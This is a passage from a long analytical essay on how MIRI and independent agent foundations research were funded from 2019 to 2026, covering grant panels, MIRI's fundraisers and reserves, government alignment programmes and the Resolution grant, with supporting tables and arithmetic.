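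One recommender in the $9.6 million round thought such ties gave insiders a large advantage. Insiders knew the money existed and what the panel wanted to hear, and a recommender with little time would naturally trust an applicant whom friends could vouch for. Outsiders with equally good projects might never apply.

The funds responded with rules about conflicts of interest. LTFF managers disclosed their connections when they explained a grant, as Habryka did with his housemate and his employer. In a later formal policy, the fund said its managers expected to know many applicants already, so few conflicts should stop a grant or exclude a manager from the decision entirely. The fund relied on openness to make up for this.

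SFF was stricter, at least in the $9.6 million round. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or give the applicant money. The applicant could still get a grant through another recommender, because the S-process requires only one enthusiastic recommender. But one recommender thought that his exclusion had cost an applicant a fair amount of money.

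SFF also asks outside organisations for their opinions on proposed grants. These opinions aren't binding, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. Early messages to recommenders wrongly suggested that the panel could veto a grant, and SFF's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake.

Such rules can prevent personal favours, but they can do little about shared beliefs. Habryka's reasons for supporting MIRI included its part in creating LessWrong, the site he now ran, and Yudkowsky's essays and fiction, which he credited with helping to create the community of people worried about human extinction. Ordinary rules wouldn't count that as a conflict of interest. Yet someone who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing is more likely to find MIRI's assumptions natural, and a panel of such people could all make the same mistake even if every member were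 honest.

Excluding everyone with this background would have left few people who understood the research. Wei Dai had run into the same difficulty in 2017 when he tried to name independent experts on MIRI's agenda. Making the panel more varied was a better option than excluding them, and SFF moved in that direction in 2024, when it divided its recommenders into a main group and two others concerned with fairness and freedom (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). But by then MIRI had mostly stopped doing the research that an outsider might have questioned.

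### Panels and paper reviews

SFF's panels and the LTFF's managers mostly judged people and organisations, whereas Open Philanthropy's reviewers had judged theorems. The panels had a practical advantage in 2019 and 2020, because nobody could send private results to anonymous professors for review. They could also compare MIRI with other uses of the money, which reviewers could not do by reading *Inductive Coherence*.

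But a panel that relies on trust has few ways to find out that it is wrong. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers found a faulty proof and an unexpectedly good paper, which could have surprised MIRI's friends as well as its critics. A recommender who liked MIRI because its staff seemed honest and able would have learned nothing like this by talking to them again.

The panels also worked quickly. In the $9.6 million round, usually one person investigated each applicant, for a few hours at most, and some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after little investigation. Dewey alone had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. At $100 an hour, such work would cost $10,000, which is a fifth of Habryka's $50,000 grant and clearly too much for a grant of that size, but less than 2% of the $543,000 that Tallinn gave in late 2020. MIRI had presented logical induction in confidence before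 publishing it, so secrecy need not have ruled out a review of the newer research.

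## MIRI's income after its research wound down, 2020 to 2026

MIRI held no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) gave two reasons for not appealing to donors in December 2020, as it normally would have. The research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and it wanted firmer plans before asking donors for money. It had also received about $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from others.

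This was about $1 million short of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020, a little over $7.4 million. MIRI could have asked the public for the rest, but the money would have been for a research programme that its leaders had just lost faith in.

In November 2021 MIRI again said it would hold no formal fundraiser, though it still took part in Giving Tuesday and other matches. By then it hardly needed one. The two large cryptocurrency gifts of that May and Open Philanthropy's payment for the year came to

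$15.6 million + $4.4 million + $4.4 million = $24.4 million.

MIRI spent between $22 million and $26 million from 2021 to 2024, so three donors had paid for roughly four years of work in advance. MIRI also received smaller gifts and investment returns.

### The end of support for agent foundations

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it. When it turned to policy and public communication in 2023, it sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They thought governments might be easier to persuade than before, because the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than MIRI's leaders had expected. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change. She thought research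 was still what MIRI did best, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theory for safety standards.

The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had started the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, as MIRI did for AI Impacts. Hosting it would have let donors who still believed in the research pay for it through MIRI, but MIRI decided to part ways with the team instead. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding.

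MIRI expected to end that year with $16 million, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. A reader of the announcement asked why MIRI, which wanted to halt AI development, wouldn't sponsor the research that a halt would make time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He thought it was good on balance that the work existed.

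The reader's question was fair, because if the research was merely too slow, a successful halt would remove the objection. Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason for doubt, which was their belief that people should find ways to make human minds more capable before attempting the technical problem. The reader had anticipated this, and pointed out that these more capable people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. That seems right, unless MIRI's leaders thought the existing work would be useless to such people.

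Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team. The reader now thought the researchers would be better off at an institution that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas.

### The cancelled fundraiser of 2024

MIRI planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but called it off. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. This was more than MIRI had expected, because it had spent less than planned in 2024 and the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves had risen.

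MIRI's target of two years of reserves was higher than in 2019, when it said in its appeal that 1.25 to 1.5 years was "exactly where we want to be".

MIRI still invited donations, partly to find out who would support its new strategy. It didn't know how many of the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also fund policy work. One reader found it odd that the update included so little about what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over similar organisations. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the update had few details, and said it was reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

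In 2025 the reserves ran down quickly. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left if it raised nothing more. Gifts and investment returns before the December appeal must therefore have come to only about

$10 million − ($16 million − $7.1 million) = $1.1 million.

Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller that autumn, but it had cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it had brought in.

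### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI's $6 million goal included the $1.6 million match from SFF, and it also set a stretch goal of $10 million. With a budget of $8 million, MIRI would by its 2019 standard have wanted reserves of only

1.25 × $8 million = $10 million to 1.5 × $8 million = $12 million,

and it already expected to have $10 million. So MIRI was asking for security and room to grow, and was in no immediate danger if it missed the goal. It did say that it might hire one or two new communications staff or many more, partly depending on the money.

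For most of the month it looked likely to lose much of the match. At one point donors had given about $273,000, and a reader who extended the trend to 31 December arrived at $368,000, which would have left more than $1.2 million of SFF's offer unclaimed. The figures that MIRI later published show how late the money came:

| When | Given by donors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
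| 25 to 30 December | $705,157 | 39% |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |
| Total | $1,802,437 | 100% |

With the full match, the total was $3,402,437, or 57% of the goal. MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437 in one place, probably by mistake, since the donations and the match add up to the lower figure. In January MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million from donors, barely enough to secure the match. It added the rest after reconciling items such as pledges, cheques in the post and employers' matching gifts.

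MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true only if the match is included. Without the match, it raised $1.8 million, compared with about $2.2 million in 2017 without the poker players' match. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices had fallen in late 2025, whereas they were booming in 2017.

About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, averaging roughly $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. MIRI had worried that its old supporters would not follow it into policy, and these figures are fairly reassuring on that point. The number of donors is less impressive given MIRI's new publicity. Interviews with the book's authors had reached millions of viewers, but almost the same number of people gave in 2017 (358) and 2018 (348), when MIRI was raising money for research that few donors could understand.

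### What the match added

A part-time SFF employee said during the drive that any unclaimed matching money would go back to Tallinn, and guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" outright if MIRI had not asked for a match. MIRI had in effect risked most of a grant to give other people a reason to donate. SFF wanted to reward applicants for doing this because it could then rely partly on other donors' judgment.

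A donor deciding in December had reason to expect that a gift would increase what SFF paid. But donors ended up giving $202,000 more than was needed for the full match, so no single gift smaller than that changed SFF's payment. If nobody had given on 31 December, though, MIRI would have lost about $380,000 of the match as well as that day's gifts.

The match was less clearly a gain for AI safety as a whole. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped recommend SFF's grants that year, wrote that there was plenty of other good work to support. Tallinn might well have spent the returned money on some of it.

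### The public argument over giving

MIRI based its appeal for donations on the book and its policy work. It said several members of the US Congress had told it that the book influenced their thinking. Its technical governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and wanted to turn such plans into specific measures that a legislator could propose.

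One reader wanted a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and what each project had cost. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, answered that MIRI was seeking money only from donors willing to fund a series of unusual experiments, most of which would fail, without a full justification of each. The employee said donors who preferred to buy a known product should give MIRI less. The reader replied that other charities also changed their projects often and still explained which had worked and how they could tell.

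The employee counted the book and agent foundations as clear successes, but said that MIRI's record couldn't help an outsider much in judging its future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried before. The employee was candid, but was asking for nearly as much trust as MIRI had needed when it kept its research private, and with less justification, because a charity can measure public communication more easily than progress in mathematics. MIRI apparently agreed, since the appeal listed, among the people MIRI still needed, someone to assess which of its arguments were working.

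Another critic argued that MIRI's leaders had formed their views before deep learning and had barely revised them since. The critic said that Yudkowsky still expected hand-written symbolic programs to lead to general AI as late as 2015 or 2016. A reader pointed to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky had rejected that approach, and the critic later acknowledged misremembering important details.

The employee said the type of AI had never been central to the argument, because any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe. He compared this to playing a strong chess program. Nobody can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. Someone else objected that MIRI was defending only the claim that advanced AI will be hard to make safe, while its book made the much stronger claim that advanced AI will kill everyone. The objection is a good one,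 because a chess program always plays against its opponent, but whether an advanced AI would act against people is the question in dispute.

The same critic also pointed out that $6 million for MIRI might otherwise go to the world's poorest people, to farm animals or to other groups working on AI safety. For donors already convinced that AI policy came first, the practical question was whether to give to MIRI or to another AI safety group. Michael Dickens, one such donor, compared several organisations in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). Few others had been doing MIRI's kind of research in 2016, but by 2025 MIRI was one of several organisations working on AI policy.

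### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its $6 million goal. In January, an anonymous donor offered the remaining $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts with the results of the fundraiser. The anonymous donor is probably the Ethereum investor in MIRI's list of donors for 2026. The investor appears between Buterin and Tallinn, where a $2.9 million gift would fall if the list is ordered by size.

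By MIRI's count in January, it was just under $2.8 million short of its goal, very close to what the investor offered. If the investor would have filled a gap of any size, the small donors' gifts in December partly just saved the investor money. But their support may also have persuaded the investor to give, and nobody donating in December could have counted on the offer. One reader suspected at the time that MIRI was promoting the drive so little because it had large donors in reserve, but this was a guess, and MIRI says the investor approached it.

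Moskovitz's gift alone was more than five times what the 350 donors had given. If the earlier forecast was right, MIRI's reserves rose to about

$10 million + $3.4 million + $2.9 million + $10 million = $26.3 million,

slightly less than the tripling that MIRI reported, and enough for more than three years at $8 million a year.

MIRI didn't say why Moskovitz gave. According to a New York Times report of November 2026, quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), he worried that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. That worry fits MIRI's current message well but has no obvious connection with its mathematics. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and the New York Times expected his stake to be worth billions when the company went public.

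### How little went to foundational research

Very little of the money raised since December 2025 seems to have been meant for foundational research. MIRI's agent foundations team had left eighteen months earlier. For 2026, MIRI budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research budget was less than 30% of the total and included most of MIRI's work on governance. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research by its own staff, but gave no figure. It mentioned no condition directing either of the 2026 gifts to research.

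MIRI paid its agent foundations team's salaries up to June 2024 mostly from money it had received by 2021. After June 2024, anyone who wanted to fund this work had to look for the researchers outside MIRI.

As of early November 2026, MIRI's latest updates included a memo on China's willingness to negotiate about AI, a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book and a new channel for AI news, but no new fundraiser. MIRI planned to publish its audited 2025 accounts in late 2026. The gifts from Moskovitz and the anonymous investor arrived too late to count as 2025 income.

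## Paying for foundational research outside MIRI, 2019 to 2026

Some people had worked on agent foundations without a MIRI salary for years before MIRI's team left in 2024. They depended on the smaller funders that also supported MIRI, and mostly received much less than MIRI did. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained its grants in the most detail.

### Grants to individuals

In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, about a fifth of that round's money. Kosoy had written *Optimal Predictors*, the draft that got very mixed opinions in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. She was now building a theory of advanced AI from *learning theory*, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from data. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020), Oliver Habryka wrote that he did not fully understand her agenda and had relied mainly on references from MIRI, Oxford's Future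 of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round because he had rarely found people who could make progress on the central problems.

The following spring the LTFF gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test what he calls the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that human concepts such as "tree" follow the structure of the world closely enough that most trained AI models would arrive at similar ones. If so, it should be easier to understand what a model has learned. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

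Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, explained the reasons for supporting Wentworth in the Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021). He found Wentworth's project exciting, but said he would have supported it even if he had not, because people who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" to follow their own ideas. He used the same argument for a $3,273 grant to a student working with Michael Cohen, another researcher with a proven record, although he suspected that the guarantees in Cohen's theory would not hold in deep learning.

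A university normally gives tenure after a long review by people from other institutions. Hubinger's outside evidence was that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, all at MIRI, admired Wentworth's work. He called MIRI's researchers a good reference class for judging agent foundations, which is hard to dispute, since few other people understood the subject. But relying on them meant that MIRI's opinion counted heavily even when someone else was paying. A researcher whose ideas MIRI's staff disliked would have had a harder time finding a referee.

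The LTFF's managers also worried about people working alone. Adam Gleave said he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He still recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on alignment research. Shimi's doctorate and the hour a week of informal supervision he was getting from Hubinger reassured Gleave. The research included an attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals. Gleave doubted anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but thought trying would expose hidden assumptions.

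Funding an independent researcher through these grants cost less than funding an extra researcher at MIRI. Open Philanthropy's 2016 figures implied that each extra MIRI researcher cost $250,000 to $375,000 a year, probably including overheads. But independent researchers had no assurance of being paid the next year.

### Kosoy's group

Kosoy later managed a small team. The *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* employs two researchers, Gergely Szucs and Alex Appel, and David Manheim handles operations. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research and advocacy organisation in Israel, also received money for this work. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants, over $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $320,000 from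 FTX's Future Fund. ALTER returned most of the Future Fund money. Only the Lightspeed grant was specifically for learning-theoretic AI, so the roughly $890,000 from the other three funders overstates what Kosoy's programme received from them through ALTER.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, another charity, paid £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise *infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn when none of the possibilities it considers describes the world exactly. A good summary might have spared the next fund manager some of the difficulty Habryka had in 2020.

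### The SFF round of 2025

By 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the main identifiable patron of independent agent foundations research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these amounts, all from him:

| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program, led by the former MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
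| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $244,000 |
| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, led by Kosoy | $140,000 |
| ALTER | $82,000 |
| Total | $1,749,000 |

This total overstates the funding for foundational research, since ALTER also does other work. It was about 5% of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in the round, slightly more than the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, and about as much as MIRI spent in 2015.

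SFF published the amounts and where the support came from, but not the recommenders' reasons. Its software now included a simulated recommender that averaged the views of all the real ones, which partly offset the S-process's tendency to favour projects with a single enthusiast. It allocated $147,000 to Eisenstat's programme and nothing to MIRI. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from the three people on the panel concerned with freedom.

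Eisenstat probably had several supporters, but the panel as a whole may not have preferred his mathematics to MIRI's policy work. The software takes account of what an applicant has already been allocated, and MIRI had been allocated a great deal. Two of the recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also run MIRI and presumably couldn't recommend money for it. SFF arranged for half of Eisenstat's money to go through MIRI, which had decided a year earlier not to host the agent foundations team as a whole.

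The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also paid some applicants early. Wentworth received $200,000 of his $258,000 before the round ended, which matters to someone without an employer. SFF calculated that with another $15 million to distribute, it would have given ALTER a further $260,000, more than three times what it actually recommended for ALTER.

### Public money for other kinds of theory

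The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The official listing, *The Alignment Project*, described a £15 million fund open to researchers worldwide. New partners raised this to £27 million (roughly $36 million), according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project had more than 800 applicants. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average grant was at most £450,000.

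AISI picked out three projects to show the range of its funding. The charity LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and deliberate forgetting could shape an AI system's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, to make the resulting model more predictable.

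The economists come closest to agent foundations, because they too reason about what an agent will do given its aims and information. But they start from well-developed economic theory, and MIRI wanted to replace the theory. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* also differs from agent foundations. It is about how a model's training, and its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others, affect its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. AISI wants to understand the neural networks that companies actually train, whereas Kosoy uses the same branch of mathematics to study ideal learners.

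OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explained that independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, and that in many kinds of inquiry AI companies have no special advantage. OpenAI was therefore funding theory it could not sell, with a contribution nearly as large as MIRI's planned budget for 2026. But it did so as a donor, through a government programme that chose the projects.

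Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backs the Alignment Project. Its own Safeguarded AI programme supports mathematical methods for stating what an AI system may do and checking that it stays within those limits. This work is closer to program verification than to agent foundations. MIRI left verification out of its agenda because the field had an active community, and that community gives a public agency researchers to fund and others to review them.

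Abstract work can attract ordinary science funding, at least when it belongs to an existing field. The Topos Institute, for example, works on applications of category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Its *Supporters* page lists ARIA, the US National Science Foundation and two US military research funders among its sources of grants. The page also lists Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Blake Borgeson, all of whom gave to MIRI.

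### Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small alignment theory group, launched a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they thought alignment was "not on track". In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and up to $52 million more depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. A year earlier, SFF had recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, three-quarters of it conditional on matching donations.

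Resolution says that the experimental methods of AI companies are unlikely to show in advance that a superintelligent system will be safe. It seeks reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well where people can't easily control it. One goal is to prove *asymptotic guarantees*, meaning that with enough training and data the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level.

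Like the MIRI results that reviewers criticised in 2016, such guarantees hold only in the limit. Resolution also expects to prove them only for simplified training processes, not for neural networks. It therefore plans to pair the proofs with experiments and move real training closer to the conditions the theorems assume. MIRI had no such plan for *Inductive Coherence*, and having one probably makes Resolution's theory easier to test.

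Resolution plans to pursue many ideas at once, any of which could fail. Suppose it has five, each with a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

They are unlikely to be independent, because Resolution expects AI to do much of the work on all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this automation works in time, and that each idea then has a 20% chance of success, but none if it doesn't. Each idea still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

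0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 34%.

Spreading the money still helps a lot in this example, but no number of further ideas could raise the chance above 50%.

Resolution's case for automation is that AI systems now do original mathematics, and it cited their disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. It argues that theory suits automation because researchers can use proofs as well as experiments to filter out false progress. Resolution sees the arrival of such AI as a reason to spend, whereas in 2011 Karnofsky thought the prospect of it was a reason to wait. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI systems lack the judgment of the best researchers. Agent foundations consists largely of looking for definitions, so it may gain less from automation than most theory.

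### The former MIRI team

Resolution didn't mention agent foundations when it announced the grant. Its launch post lists the subject once, as one of three topics under game theory, which is one of five research areas. Resolution hopes that some deep ideas from such long-term agendas will have practical uses in current language models.

Resolution nonetheless hired much of MIRI's old team. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team consists of Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and himself, and that it will continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". They are working on what concepts are, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. MIRI stopped funding this kind of research in 2024, and three of the five members had worked on it there.

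Gillen argues for continuing the work, though he thinks it is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing or stopping the race is generally a higher priority than technical research. MIRI's leaders largely agree on both points, but they decided to stop paying for the mathematics. The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen isn't sure how much that will help. He had worried that Resolution might make AI more capable, and said that joining didn't mean he endorsed everything it does.

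If Resolution reaches its planned 40 to 80 staff, five people would be 6% to 12.5% of them. An equal share per head of the unconditional money would be

$108 million × 5 ÷ 80 ≈ $7 million to $108 million × 5 ÷ 40 = $13.5 million.

The true figure could be much lower, because computing and security will take up a large part of the budget and the team may need little of either. It could also be higher, since the team plans to recruit. Even the lower estimate is about four times what SFF recommended for independent researchers in 2025.

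Resolution admits that it could also draw people away from smaller groups, and it has set aside a small part of the grant for work elsewhere. It does not plan to train researchers who still need a lot of supervision, though the agent foundations team intends to take interns and junior researchers later.

### How the sums compare

From 2015 to 2020, when research was its main activity, MIRI spent about $23 million. The table sets the other sums against that figure.

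| Money | Amount | Relative to MIRI's spending, 2015–20 | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF grant to Wentworth, 2021 | $35,000 | 0.2% | Agent foundations |
| LTFF grant to Kosoy, 2020 | $100,000 | 0.4% | Learning theory of ideal agents |
| SFF's seven recipients, 2025 | $1.75 million | 8% | Mostly agent foundations |
| Alignment Project | about $36 million | 160% | Mostly other theory, and experiments |
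| Resolution | $108–160 million | 470–700% | Mostly other theory, with one agent foundations team |

Resolution's unconditional money probably exceeds everything MIRI has ever received. A charity's total income equals what it has spent plus what it still has. MIRI spent about $23 million from 2015 to 2020 and about $31 million from 2021 to 2025, and held about $26 million early in 2026:

$23 million + $31 million + $26 million = $80 million.

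MIRI's spending before 2015 would add less than $10 million. So one grant to a new organisation was larger than 26 years of donations to MIRI, even without counting the conditional $52 million.

### What funders asked for in 2016 and 2026

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after a long review of its papers. Coefficient Giving confirmed $160 million for Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It began as Resolution's only funder, although it had once preferred to supply no more than half of MIRI's budget. Longer-term support for MIRI had depended mostly on its research, whereas Resolution's extra $52 million depends on whether it can hire people and use computing power. Those conditions are much easier to check, but meeting them is weaker evidence of the research's quality.

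Part of the explanation is that Resolution's founders already had the kind of record that MIRI lacked. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had helped develop the main technique companies use to align their models, and had been chief scientist at AISI. Coefficient Giving also had much more money to give. Its *Project Tailwind* is an open call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, whereas in 2016 the funder was deciding whether a few more researchers at MIRI were worth funding.

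AISI's criteria are closer to those of 2016. It scored applicants on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team ability, and helped shortlisted applicants improve their account of how the research would make a difference. A proposal like MIRI's 2014 agenda would probably have scored well on innovation and badly on actionability. Both AISI and Resolution want theory that people can apply to deep learning, as Open Philanthropy's advisers did ten years earlier. Agent foundations has more money than before largely because it is now a small part of a programme built around that preference.

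Funding may grow much further if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected new AI fortunes to then add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Only a small part of that would go to safety research, and even less to theory. The money would also tie independent researchers' income to the value of the companies whose systems they study, much as MIRI's income rose with the price of ether in 2017 and 2021.

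## Did the money change the research?

MIRI spent eight times as much in 2020 as in 2014. Between those years, it took on a machine-learning agenda, let it lapse, and began a group of private projects that needed programmers as well as mathematicians. Money could have driven these changes by limiting how many researchers MIRI had, at least until about 2017, after which the limit may have been finding people to hire. Funders may also have influenced which problems the researchers chose.

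| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) | Years of spending covered | Research staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.6 | – |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 2.4 | 14 |
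| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.2 | – |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 4.4 | – |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 4.5 | – |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 2.9 | – |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.3 | – |

The financial figures come from the Forms 990 in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. Accountants reviewed MIRI's accounts for 2012 to 2015 and have audited its accounts for every year since, because California requires an audit once a charity raises more than $2 million.

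Revenue leaves out changes in the value of investments that MIRI still held, so net assets don't rise by exactly revenue minus spending. In 2018, for example, the tax form gives revenue of $5,708,399, but according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* the audited figure was $4,919,510. The lower figure matches the rise in net assets:

$4,919,510 − $3,660,550 = $1,258,960.

The difference probably comes from a fall in the value of MIRI's investments. Revenue for 2021 includes the whole anonymous MKR gift, although MIRI could not spend most of it until later. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, well above the $5.6 million it had forecast that winter.

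The tax forms don't give the number of researchers, so the last column is based on MIRI's own statements. In December 2019 MIRI said it had gained eight research staff in two years, and that a ninth would bring the team to 20, so it had about 11 at the end of 2017 and 19 at the end of 2019. The earlier counts cover research fellows and assistant fellows, while the later ones include engineers. The 2013 figure is based on the assumption that nobody left in 2014.

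### Money as the limit, 2014 to 2016

If a lack of money was holding MIRI back, it should have hired soon after its income rose and saved little. MIRI did both in 2015, after tying its growth plans to that summer's fundraiser. The research team doubled from three to six, according to Malo (2016), the annual review by MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon. Spending rose by 74%, and MIRI ended the year with a surplus of $6,794.

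The evidence for 2016 is more mixed. In January 2016, MIRI said that a team of about ten would need close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. It received $2.36 million in 2016, but still had only seven researchers in March 2017. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) said the team had grown somewhat more slowly than expected. MIRI had slowed its hiring to give its 2015 recruits time to settle in. It also had to cancel a project with Stuart Russell, for which it had won a $75,000 grant, because it couldn't fill the research post in time.

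Yet late in 2016 MIRI (2016) called itself "still fairly funding-constrained" and said that gifts that winter would strongly affect its hiring in 2017 and 2018. This was reasonable, because Open Philanthropy had promised its $500,000 for only one year. Without that grant, MIRI's income exceeded its spending by just

$2,358,852 − $500,000 − $1,764,736 = $94,116,

which would not have paid for even one more permanent researcher at the cost implied by Open Philanthropy's figures, $250,000 to $375,000 a year. Money was therefore still a real limit in 2016, although MIRI was also having some trouble finding people and absorbing them.

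Open Philanthropy's decision not to give $1.5 million a year is the clearest case of a funder's judgment keeping the team small. The money would have paid for four to six more researchers, bringing MIRI from seven to between 11 and 13. MIRI reached 11 by the end of 2017 anyway and 14 a year later, so the decision delayed its growth by perhaps a year. The delay may have affected the kind of work more than the number of people. In 2016 MIRI would most likely have spent the money on mathematicians, but by 2018 it was looking mainly for software engineers.

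### The plan for ten new researchers

MIRI had planned to grow slowly to a budget of $3–4 million and then stay at 13 to 17 research staff. In December 2017 it dropped this limit and set out to hire about ten people over the next two years (MIRI 2017). It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

It could easily afford this. The surplus from 2017 alone was $3.81 million, enough to employ ten to fifteen more researchers for a year:

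$3.81 million ÷ $375,000 ≈ 10

$3.81 million ÷ $250,000 ≈ 15.

A careful charity might hesitate to hire permanent staff on the strength of one good year, and MIRI had just raised its target for reserves from one year of spending to a year and a half. But on its 2018 budget that target was only

1.5 × $2.8 million = $4.2 million,

and it held $7.65 million.

MIRI still hired slowly. In late November 2018, with half the time gone, MIRI (2018) had gained two research staff and thought that ten was still "doable (though ambitious)". By the following May it had gained three in total, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lowered the forecast to between six and eight by the end of the year. MIRI then gained five more in about seven months, so it finished 2019 with eight new research staff, one of them on a six-month trial, and a ninth due to start in February.

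MIRI very nearly carried out its plan, but it made most of the hires while spending $1.3 million more than it took in. In 2018, when it had the most money to spare, it gained only three people. This is good evidence that hiring, rather than money, had come to limit its growth.

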